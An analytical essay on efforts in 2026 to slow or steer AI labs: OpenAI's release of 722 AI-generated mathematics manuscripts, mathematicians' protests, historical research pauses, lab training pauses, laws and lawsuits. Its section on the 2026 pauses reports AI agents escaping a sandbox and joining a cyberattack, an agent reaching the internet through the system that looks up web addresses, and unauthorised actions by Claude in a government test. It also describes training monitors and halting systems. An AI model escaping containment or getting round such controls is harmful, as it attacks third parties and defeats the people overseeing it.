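AGMAI asked mathematicians what responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), eight days after the group's launch. AGMAI begins by asking some labs to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other scientists cannot use, a request that goes beyond release.

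The rest of the document assumes they won't. It recommends that results a mathematician fully understands go through the usual channels of preprints, journal submissions and talks. For results that nobody yet understands, labs should publish promptly, use their models to make the proofs as readable as possible, and pay for the human work of understanding them. Mathematicians should lead that work, and existing non-profit institutions should decide who gets the money.

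A "clear plurality" of respondents supported the recommendations, meaning more than supported any alternative but not necessarily a majority. The survey's scenario was a lab that had announced many results without details. The survey therefore measures opinion about release among people who chose to reply, and cannot show how many mathematicians wanted the labs to stop.

The two parts of the advice also partly conflict. A lab that releases its results as soon as possible has a new reason to produce more, since each release brings attention. AGMAI may have judged that hiding finished proofs would be worse, because mathematicians could then spend years on problems a company had already solved.

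### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, a week after the recommendations, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to a single agent.

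*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the fullest early tally. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, as fully solved and reported special cases for another 27%. Only about a fifth of the results were counterexamples, which are often easier to find by searching than a general proof. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer judged at least three results to be of the kind that earns a Fields Medal. One of these settled a version of Hilbert's tenth problem that asks whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions.

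Two figures are in circulation for the share that a computer has checked. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42%, while a November post by the Xena Project, which encourages mathematicians to use Lean, put the share at about 45%. Both can be right, because the first figure appears to count problems and the second counts papers, and they are a month apart. Leech and colleagues also mention 45%, but as the share of problems that OpenAI's model had solved in an earlier batch. The two lists of problems differed, so the fall from 45% to 9% doesn't mean that the model had become worse.

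OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of their release because of errors, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. The company also repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

They estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000, based on an average of about three hours of the computing available to a ChatGPT Pro user. The August results, at about $200 each, fall within that range. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million.

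### Who picked the problems

Mathematicians had posed these problems, most of them long before, and OpenAI decided which ones to give its model. Nobody outside the company had a veto. A mathematician picks one problem and gives it several years, so the choice reflects a judgement about what is worth knowing. However, a lab that can attempt 4,000 problems for a few million dollars hardly has to choose, and which ones it solves then depends on the model's abilities.

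If half the list had come from combinatorics and half from geometry, and the model had solved 15% of the combinatorics problems and 3.6% of the geometry problems, it would have produced 300 results in combinatorics and 72 in geometry. About four fifths of the new results would then be in combinatorics, although the list was split evenly. The Leiden Declaration warned about this drift, which can happen without anyone at the lab preferring the easier subject. Asking the lab to choose more thoughtfully would therefore barely help. A lab could reduce the imbalance by training a model that is better at geometry, or mathematicians could reduce it by treating the 300 combinatorics results as less important.

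Mathematicians keep more control over what happens to a result after it is published. According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), the mathematicians advising OpenAI called the publication "the beginning, not the completion". Someone still has to work out which of the 722 manuscripts contain ideas worth teaching, and a lab can't do that by publishing more manuscripts.

### The call for a boycott and the shepherds

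On 7 October, the Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI (AHM, 2026). The association called the release a demonstration of power rather than scholarship. It argued that nobody in mathematics had asked for the work, and that OpenAI had ignored AGMAI's central premise while claiming legitimacy from the group.

In a quieter attempt at independence on the same day, Caltech (2026) and the American Institute of Mathematics (AIM) announced an AI platform built by and for mathematicians, which aims to organise and synthesise mathematical work without losing its human side. Such a platform could give mathematicians more say over how they use AI, but it would give them no say over which problems the labs work on.

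OpenAI's next release, on 26 October, was smaller and more careful. It covered the Kakeya conjecture, which asks how little room one needs to turn a needle; the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how hard certain logical puzzles are for computers; and the existence of the theory that describes quarks. OpenAI asked the outside experts who advised it on publication to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to understand each discovery.

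The boycott had been running for nineteen days by then, and OpenAI had still found willing experts in three fields. A wider boycott could cause real difficulty, because a lab that wants scientists to understand and vouch for its proofs needs their cooperation. But a mathematician who refuses to shepherd an existing proof gives up influence over its release, and the lab can ask a colleague instead.

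### AGMAI's requests and OpenAI's conduct

The table compares AGMAI's recommendations of 29 September with OpenAI's conduct during the following month.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Continued. Its model found the proof of the Kakeya conjecture on 18 October. |
| Release significant results as soon as possible | Released the manuscripts seven days later. |
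| Credit earlier ideas and write each proof in the style of a normal paper | Partly. It published papers, and the one on the zeta function places itself among existing methods. Judging the rest takes a specialist in each subject. |
| Use a scholarly repository that no lab controls | Used its own repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, with a public record of withdrawals and repairs. |
| Publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the cost | Published prompts and summaries for ten problems, and an average figure for computing. |
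| Check proofs formally as far as possible | Supplied complete Lean proofs for about 42%. |
| Explain how it chose the problems and how many attempts failed | At least partly. It gave the total of about 4,000, so readers can work out that roughly 3,600 attempts brought no reported progress. |
| Support human understanding without directing it, and let independent non-profits allocate the money | Asked outside experts to organise the work on the October 26 results. OpenAI chose the experts, and they chose the strategy. |

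AGMAI also asked labs not to treat results as marketing. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether a company has complied, because a famous proof is publicity for the model that found it even if the company's announcement is modest.

OpenAI complied best with requests that required little sacrifice or served its own interests. Lean proofs protect a company from embarrassment, and releasing results quickly secures credit. It did worst on requests to give up the research itself and control of the repository. The missing prompts are harder to explain. If most results came from a single prompt, publishing the other 362 sets would have taken little work, so the company may have wanted to keep the wording from its rivals. It may also have run out of time in a week.

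### Did pressure change only the release?

The events of the autumn suggest that mathematicians changed how OpenAI released its results but not whether it produced them. In August the company announced ten results with an inflated claim about their novelty. By late October it was asking experts how to publish results before releasing them. OpenAI said it was still changing its release process in response to feedback from academics, and Hairer traces AGMAI's origin to OpenAI's response to the medallists. The company might have become more careful anyway, as its results grew more important and errors more embarrassing, but the sequence of dates makes outside pressure the likelier main cause.

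The release of 6 October does not prove that the work continued, though AHM treated it as proof that OpenAI had ignored AGMAI. The model had solved more than 100 of the problems in that release before AGMAI made any request, and AGMAI itself wanted quick publication. OpenAI could have stopped all testing on 29 September and still published hundreds of manuscripts a week later. The Kakeya proof is better evidence, because the model found it nineteen days after the request.

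OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because of a containment failure. The people in charge could therefore interrupt the work for at least eleven days without losing the company. They evidently did not consider the request from nine mathematicians a sufficient reason to do so again.

This makes the case less one-sided than the process model suggests. Competition may explain why OpenAI did not want to stop, but nobody has shown that OpenAI could not have stopped. A refusal to stop looks the same from outside whether a director fears falling behind or disagrees that the work does harm. OpenAI's managers may believe that more solved problems are good for mathematics, as several mathematicians do.

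### What the rival lab was solving

Applying the replacement test means asking what would have happened if OpenAI had agreed to AGMAI's request. The answer depends partly on Anthropic, whose employees worked on two of the same famous problems that autumn.

A refusal by OpenAI might have delayed a Navier–Stokes solution by well over the 73 days between the two announcements, but Buckmaster's complaint suggests a shorter delay. If he already had a co-author at Anthropic in early September, a rival effort was under way before OpenAI announced anything, and a solution might have appeared within weeks without OpenAI. Buckmaster also suspects that OpenAI drew on his work with Codex. If it did, the two efforts were not independent, and their closeness in time would be weak evidence of how replaceable either lab was. OpenAI's records of who could see his sessions, and of when its model first tried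 the problem, could settle this.

The Riemann hypothesis gives a second comparison. It states that all the interesting zeros of the zeta function lie on the center line of a vertical strip. Before October, mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a sliver of the strip that narrows with height. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts, 199 pages long, excluded them from an eighth of the strip on each side. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said no one had imagined proving this result without also proving the full hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis 45 days later.

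Two competing labs worked on the same problem in the same season, as the process model predicts for the agenda. But OpenAI might not have solved the problem if Anthropic had held back. A partial result can come from a method that goes no further, and Calegari's surprise suggests that specialists did not see this one as a step in a known approach. OpenAI was at least willing to spend extra effort on the problem, since it reported using more than its standard procedure for the result.

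Hundreds of the other October problems have no such rival. If OpenAI had left them alone, another lab with a similarly strong model could have solved many of them for a few hundred dollars each. But that lab would have had to choose to work on them, and a minor question in algebra attracts far less publicity than the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's decision therefore probably mattered most for obscure problems, where it might have made a difference of years, and less for the famous ones that caused the protest.

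A doctoral student working on an obscure question may therefore have more reason to care who runs OpenAI than a Fields medallist working on a Millennium problem.

The labs differed more in how they published than in what they targeted. Alpöge released a complete Lean proof without the conventional paper that AGMAI wanted to accompany such results. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that his attempt at a readable version came to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". MoveTheNeedle.news describes his account of the search, in which he moved from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. This account shows more about how a person guided the AI than most of the October manuscripts do.

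AGMAI had addressed its advice to every lab, but the Riemann proof shows that influence over one company does not automatically extend to its competitors. The advice also had a limit, because neither goodwill nor outside pressure could have produced a readable proof in November if the model was unable to write one. Alpöge could have waited until someone understood the argument, but he would have risked losing credit to a lab that did not wait.

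### Mathematicians who disagreed with the protest

Some mathematicians thought the work should go on. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections would not age well. In his reply, reprinted in Proofs and Prompts, he accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Geometric constructions gave way to symbolic calculation and later to proofs that rely on computers. The human-made classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, which hardly any one person could fully understand. Mathematicians also use theorems every day whose proofs they have never worked through. On this view, a proof that only a machine has checked is another tool mathematicians can use.

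Nguyen compares famous problems to finding longitude, which once attracted prizes and enormous effort. Satellite navigation has made it trivial, and nobody misses the difficulty. The comparison works for people who need a theorem for some other purpose. It is weaker for mathematicians who wanted to know why the theorem was true, since navigators never needed to understand longitude for its own sake. Nguyen's stronger point is that, because of machines, mathematicians may have to decide what is worth understanding, now that they cannot hope to understand everything that is proved. They would still have a real choice, though a narrower one than when they also picked the problems. Nguyen works for one of the companies that the medallists criticised, which is a reason to examine his argument closely but not to dismiss it.

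M. Levent Doğan found the protest naive for a different reason. He argues that companies have commercial aims, so nobody should have been surprised that these differed from the aims of mathematicians. He adds that several prominent mathematicians, above all Terence Tao, had spent years encouraging colleagues to work with AI, so if the discipline lost control, some of its leaders had contributed to the loss.

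Gowers had also declined to sign the medallists' declaration and explained why on his blog. Twelve days later, he and eight other AGMAI members asked the labs to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. He evidently wanted restraint even though he disagreed with the medallists' philosophy, so those who didn't sign the declaration did not necessarily support the labs.

Disagreement among mathematicians also limited their influence. A company facing 8,000 endorsements, a group of advisers, a boycott and a number of enthusiasts can find respected mathematicians who approve of almost anything it does. Even labs that wanted to do what mathematicians asked would have had no agreed position to follow.

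### What carries over to laboratory science

The Leiden Declaration notes that automatic proof checking gives companies an almost unlimited supply of training feedback, so the rigour of mathematics helped attract the labs. OpenAI published results on 372 problems only fifteen days after announcing more than 100 solved problems, and no outsider controlled any stage in between.

Laboratory sciences have more such stages, and the people who run experiments and approve trials can refuse or ask for changes. Mathematicians' failure to stop a line of research is therefore poor evidence that biologists or doctors would fail too. If the process model had failed in mathematics, where an AI lab faces so few obstacles to a result, it would have been hard to defend anywhere else. Its partial success there is much weaker evidence that it holds in other fields.

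Outside researchers may have less influence over a company's release of results in fields other than mathematics. Miller could recognise his argument within days because he had the whole proof. Biologists who doubt a company's result have to repeat an experiment, which may take months and require materials that the company owns. This makes it harder for them to shame the company into a correction, and the company can keep the credit for longer before anyone finds a mistake.

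A wrong result also does less harm in mathematics than in medicine. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and repaired fourteen, and the errors mostly wasted readers' time. An error rate that is tolerable for 722 proofs would be unacceptable for 722 drugs, so a company that rushed a release in medicine would face regulators and courts as well as angry specialists.

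## Attempts to slow, stop or redirect research

In July 1974, eleven American molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, everyone complied. If the process model were wholly right, such a request would fail or would only delay work that somebody was bound to do. Several later attempts at restraint can be compared with this one on who decided, how many rivals there were, what researchers gave up by abstaining, whether others could detect cheating, and how long the restraint lasted.

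### Recombinant DNA, edited embryos and mirror bacteria

In a 1974 letter to *Science*, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten others asked for a pause on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. The pause would cover experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or that put DNA from animal viruses into them. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique and had the most to lose by waiting, both signed. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976. It began to relax them a few years later, when the dangers looked smaller than scientists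 had feared.

The pause ended because scientists agreed on something to replace it, rather than because anyone defied it. But it lasted only seven months, few laboratories could do the experiments, and there were no commercial products yet.

The rules came under more strain once researchers were racing to make a product. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat insulin genes using a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the bacteria and started again. A Harvard team took its work on human insulin to a British military laboratory to meet the containment rules. Genentech, the company that Boyer had co-founded, and its partners built the human gene chemically, which the rules did not cover, and were the first to make human insulin in bacteria, in 1978. The rules probably affected who won and how, but someone would have made human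 insulin in bacteria at around that time anyway.

The norm against heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants inherit, has been breached more seriously. An international summit in December 2015 concluded that it would be irresponsible to use the technique in a pregnancy until it was safe and had broad public support. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans but had not raised the alarm publicly. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

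His case shows that a norm can do little to stop one determined person with cheap tools. Yet nobody raced to catch up with him. Most scientists condemned the experiment, and for years afterwards no other scientist announced an edited child. Parents who want to avoid passing on a disease can usually have their embryos screened instead, so clinics lose little by not offering editing. This restraint may not last, since at least two American start-ups said in 2025 that they would research embryo editing.

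In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* tried to stop a line of research at a much earlier stage. Mirror bacteria would be made of molecules that are mirror images of those in all known life. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread largely unchecked. The scientists thought nobody could make one for at least a decade, and they asked researchers not to try and funders not to pay for the work unless strong evidence showed it to be safe. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. The request rules out little else, and leaves scientists free to make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. It is too early to call the request a success, because nobody has yet been close enough to making a mirror bacterium to test it.

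### Grace's list and the reply to it

Katja Grace, a researcher who runs surveys on the future of AI, collected more examples in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She was answering people in AI safety who assumed nobody could slow a technology with large economic benefits. Her list includes nuclear power, human cloning, gene drives (which spread a gene through a wild population), geoengineering and new recreational drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration kept a vaccine against strep A out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about half a million people a year. In several of these cases, many countries held back without any agreement. Grace concludes people often decline to build things that would be profitable.

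The usual reply is that none of these technologies promised as much profit or power as AI. This is a good reply for most of the list. A strep vaccine would have saved many lives without making anyone very rich, and a country that clones people gains no quick advantage over one that doesn't. Barnett and colleagues rely on this distinction when they say societies can restrain only technologies that have good substitutes. AI already brings in billions of dollars a month, so a lab that abstains loses existing customers.

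Nuclear weapons are a harder case for the reply, because they do offer power. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 states might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Treaties, inspections and allies' promises of protection helped by reducing the disadvantage of going without the weapons and making cheating easier to detect. But almost every state that built the weapons has kept them. Biological weapons show how a ban can fail without inspections. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them, then secretly ran an enormous programme for about two decades.

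Grace also disputes that AI is a normal arms race, because a lab that builds an AI it can't control loses along with everybody else. In the race game between two labs, going fast gains a lab an extra 5 but does it 3 in damage. If that damage rose above 5, the lab would do better by being careful, whatever its rival did. Her argument therefore depends on what the people in charge believe about the danger, and those beliefs changed a good deal in the summer of 2026.

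### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

In July, thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, the closed environment where the company tests unreleased models. Hundreds of them joined a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July, shut the agents down, and paused some of its training late that month.

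OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, partly because its model Astra might be able to carry out critically dangerous cyberattacks. The company now required software to monitor all reinforcement learning of its stronger models and to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding something suspicious. This monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the activity it watches. OpenAI wrote that its new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

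Four days before OpenAI's announcement, its main rival, Anthropic, said that it would not have to pause if it kept to its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks after the announcement, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) traces that pause to two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude took unauthorised actions during a British government test.

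The rival did slow down, but because of its own accidents. Under the process model, a lab that pauses alone should lose ground. This case can't properly test that prediction, because two leading labs paused at around the same time. OpenAI lost little in any case. On 28 August it began training the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

Incentives may also have favoured a pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Both companies were preparing to sell shares. Nolan describes them as competing to look more careful, as long as they did not lose customers by delaying. If so, a chief executive with no interest in safety might also have ordered a short pause.

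OpenAI's second pause followed a smaller incident. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through the system that looks up web addresses. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models altogether. Kahn reports that it promised to restart only after confirming the repair and having people attack the system to find other weaknesses. The stop lasted until 1 October. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI announced three weeks later that it had resumed training and internal use, with no internet access for frontier training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that a central system can now halt a job's model output within 35 seconds.

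OpenAI decided on both pauses itself, and they changed how it trains its models. But each had a limited purpose and ended once the company thought it had achieved that purpose. The pauses are good evidence that a frontier lab can stop for days or weeks, but they provide little evidence about whether it could stop for a year because the research itself seemed unwise.

### Asking someone else to slow the race

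On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down later, not an immediate halt. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

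In an early count, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's had signed the open letter, though senior people were more likely to sign (Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026)). The signatories acknowledged that no lab could realistically drop out of the race alone (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). They were describing the process model, although the tool model would put them in charge. Their belief is also convenient for a company that does not want to be the first to slow down.

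Four months later, Anthropic did go first, in a modest way, and this time no incident forced it to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that careful developers and good regulation can make the danger from AI very small. He still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. But Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models.

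In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes on LessWrong, Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses a forecasting model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Both can be right because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the next model may arrive weeks later while the underlying progress hardly slows.

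Lifland measures how much the waiting period delays two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Restraint | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

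These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. If they are roughly right, Amodei's lone decision to delay pretraining barely passes the replacement test, because the company gives up six weeks of a short lead and everyone else gains a few days. A law does better on the test, but it too mostly postpones events. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which the United States could not manage without China.

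*AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the six-week delay was announced. Share prices can move for many reasons in a single morning, and buyers may have concluded that the delay would cost the company very little. Still, the rise is some evidence against any manager's claim that shareholders would never tolerate a short delay.

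Amodei argues that one company's restraint can spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but objects that Anthropic pulls its rivals into two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company wants the labs to agree on such limits and to require new safeguards before each step up. A company gives up much less by publishing a proposal than by accepting a delay, so it matters more whether OpenAI also adopts a waiting period.

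### The cases side by side

| Case | Who decided | Rivals | Cost of abstaining | Could others detect cheating? | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Leading researchers, later the NIH | Few, nearly all academic | Months of delay | Usually, through publications and grants | Seven months, until rules replaced it |
| Heritable gene editing | Scientific summits and national laws | Many able, few willing | Low, because screening often works instead | Poorly before a birth | Three years until the breach, and mostly since |
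| Mirror bacteria | Researchers in the field | Few | Low, with no product in sight | Probably, since the work would take years | Since December 2024, with little temptation so far |
| OpenAI's summer pause | The company | A few frontier labs | High by its own account, but no visible loss of position | Hardly at all from outside | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic's summer pause | The company | A few frontier labs | Unknown | Hardly at all from outside | Several weeks |
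| OpenAI's autumn pause | The company | A few frontier labs | Eleven days of training and testing | Hardly at all from outside | Eleven days |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | The company | A few frontier labs | Six weeks of a lead of perhaps a few months | Possibly, by evaluators inside the company | Due to last until January 2027 |

The attempts that lasted for years all required those involved to give up little. The AI pauses lasted for days or weeks, and both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively, though nobody outside the companies can say how much the pauses did. Seven cases are too few to show whether this difference explains how long the attempts lasted, and the AI pauses were never meant to last for years.

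### Keeping results and models back

A lab can control what it releases without slowing its research. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers, presenting results that an internal Claude model had found. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, 2026) reports that one paper describes a new attack and three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, assessed the findings that month and concluded that the attack does not break the American standards for such codes, that it will probably improve, and that organisations should continue to adopt the new codes.

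Outside reviewers therefore helped the public judge a sensitive result from the day it appeared. Mathematicians had no such help with OpenAI's results in August. The review did not require Anthropic to give up the research or the credit. If the attack had broken the standards, Anthropic would have faced a harder case. It would have had to keep quiet while banks and governments replaced their codes, and a rival might have found the same attack in the meantime. This could well happen, since Google DeepMind announced weaknesses in an older kind of encryption the same month. According to The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency also knows of separate, unpublished discoveries about codes in current use, so somebody is already withholding results.

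Labs can also withhold their models. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer thought their companies' strongest internal models were safe to release to the public (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some believed the labs could fix the problem, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

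Keeping a model internal would restrict its release but not the company's own use of it. OpenAI's Astra solved ten open problems before anyone outside the company could use it, and an unreleased model can help build its successor. Anthropic replied to Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Anthropic's 14-day wait is more interesting here because it restricts what the company itself does with a new model.

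### Laws, a lawsuit and two summits

Most of the American laws passed so far require labs to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report such incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). An Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

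None of these laws limits the pace of research or forbids a line of it. Their fines would not slow a lab that wanted to ignore them. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter. The laws are more useful for detection, because regulators who learn of incidents and read audits are better placed to enforce a stricter law later. Amodei now wants a stricter federal law. His proposal, which Lifland quotes, would let the government block a dangerous model's release, and also its training or use inside the company. He wants states to remain free to go further.

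On 12 November, non-profits including Public Citizen sued in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings about the danger, as Claims Journal reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Granting the request would solve the problem the letter's signatories complain of, because it would stop five competitors at once. But it would be an extraordinary use of consumer law and would not bind Chinese labs. The suit might still matter if it forces the companies to hand over internal records about why they continued development.

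Amodei and many politicians give China as their reason for not stopping. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should remain under human control (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. So far the talks have not limited AI releases or the pace of development, though the incident channel is a first step toward the trust that a limit would need.

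Almost none of these measures apply to the research agenda. AGMAI's request to stop testing advanced mathematics on proprietary models was an exception, and OpenAI did not follow it. The labs have changed their own agendas somewhat. Nolan reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April, and Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, notes that it is also moving researchers from improving its models to making them safer. A waiting period could also shift the agenda as a side effect. During the two weeks when a new model is not allowed to improve its successor, it is still allowed to work on proteins or prime numbers, so some of its time could go to other sciences.

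### Where AI research differs from the cases that held

In 1974, biologists could name the experiments they feared and let other research continue. General AI models are harder to restrict this way, because the training that makes a model better at finding enzymes may also make it better at breaking into computers. A ban on AI-led improvement of AI would be narrower than a ban on better models, and Amodei's waiting period is a limited version of that narrower ban. But he points out that labs have used AI for years to write code and filter data, so someone would have to decide where ordinary help ends and AI-led improvement begins.

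Few companies can train frontier models, which should make agreement among them easier. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that when tests reveal a dangerous ability in one developer's model, all frontier developers should pause the related work until they have adequate safeguards. The proposed versions range from a voluntary custom to a legal duty. In the summer of 2026, two labs each paused after their own accidents, but the full scheme would have required other frontier developers to pause too. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, Google and Meta would also have had to stop. Competitors who agree to slow down together may also break competition law, so the scheme would probably need government approval.

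Detection is a serious weakness of these attempts. Recombinant DNA researchers had to publish to get credit, and the NIH knew whom it was paying, but an AI lab can train a model for months without telling anyone. Outsiders sometimes notice when an agent escapes. Kahn reports that the research firm Transluce found signs of an OpenAI agent attacking a cryptocurrency exchange around 20 September. But outsiders can't see whether a lab has restarted a paused training run. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of employees, could provide this at one lab, and Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators at every lab.

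Holding back in AI means giving up a lot, because no substitute offers what a better model does. But the labs now bear some of the danger themselves. A company whose agents attack government websites can expect lawsuits, staff departures and angry customers, so it has its own reasons to stop for repairs. Those reasons no longer apply once the repairs are done, and the case for a longer pause would have to rest on harms that fall mostly on other people.

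Biologists also had a funder that could enforce the rules by withholding money. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, and no single investor could do the same. The nearest equivalent is control over computing power, which a few companies supply and governments can regulate. Lifland and his colleagues want to cap how much of it a lab may use for AI research, which an inspector can measure. The caps would last only if China accepted similar ones, and American labs are rarely more than a year ahead of their Chinese rivals.
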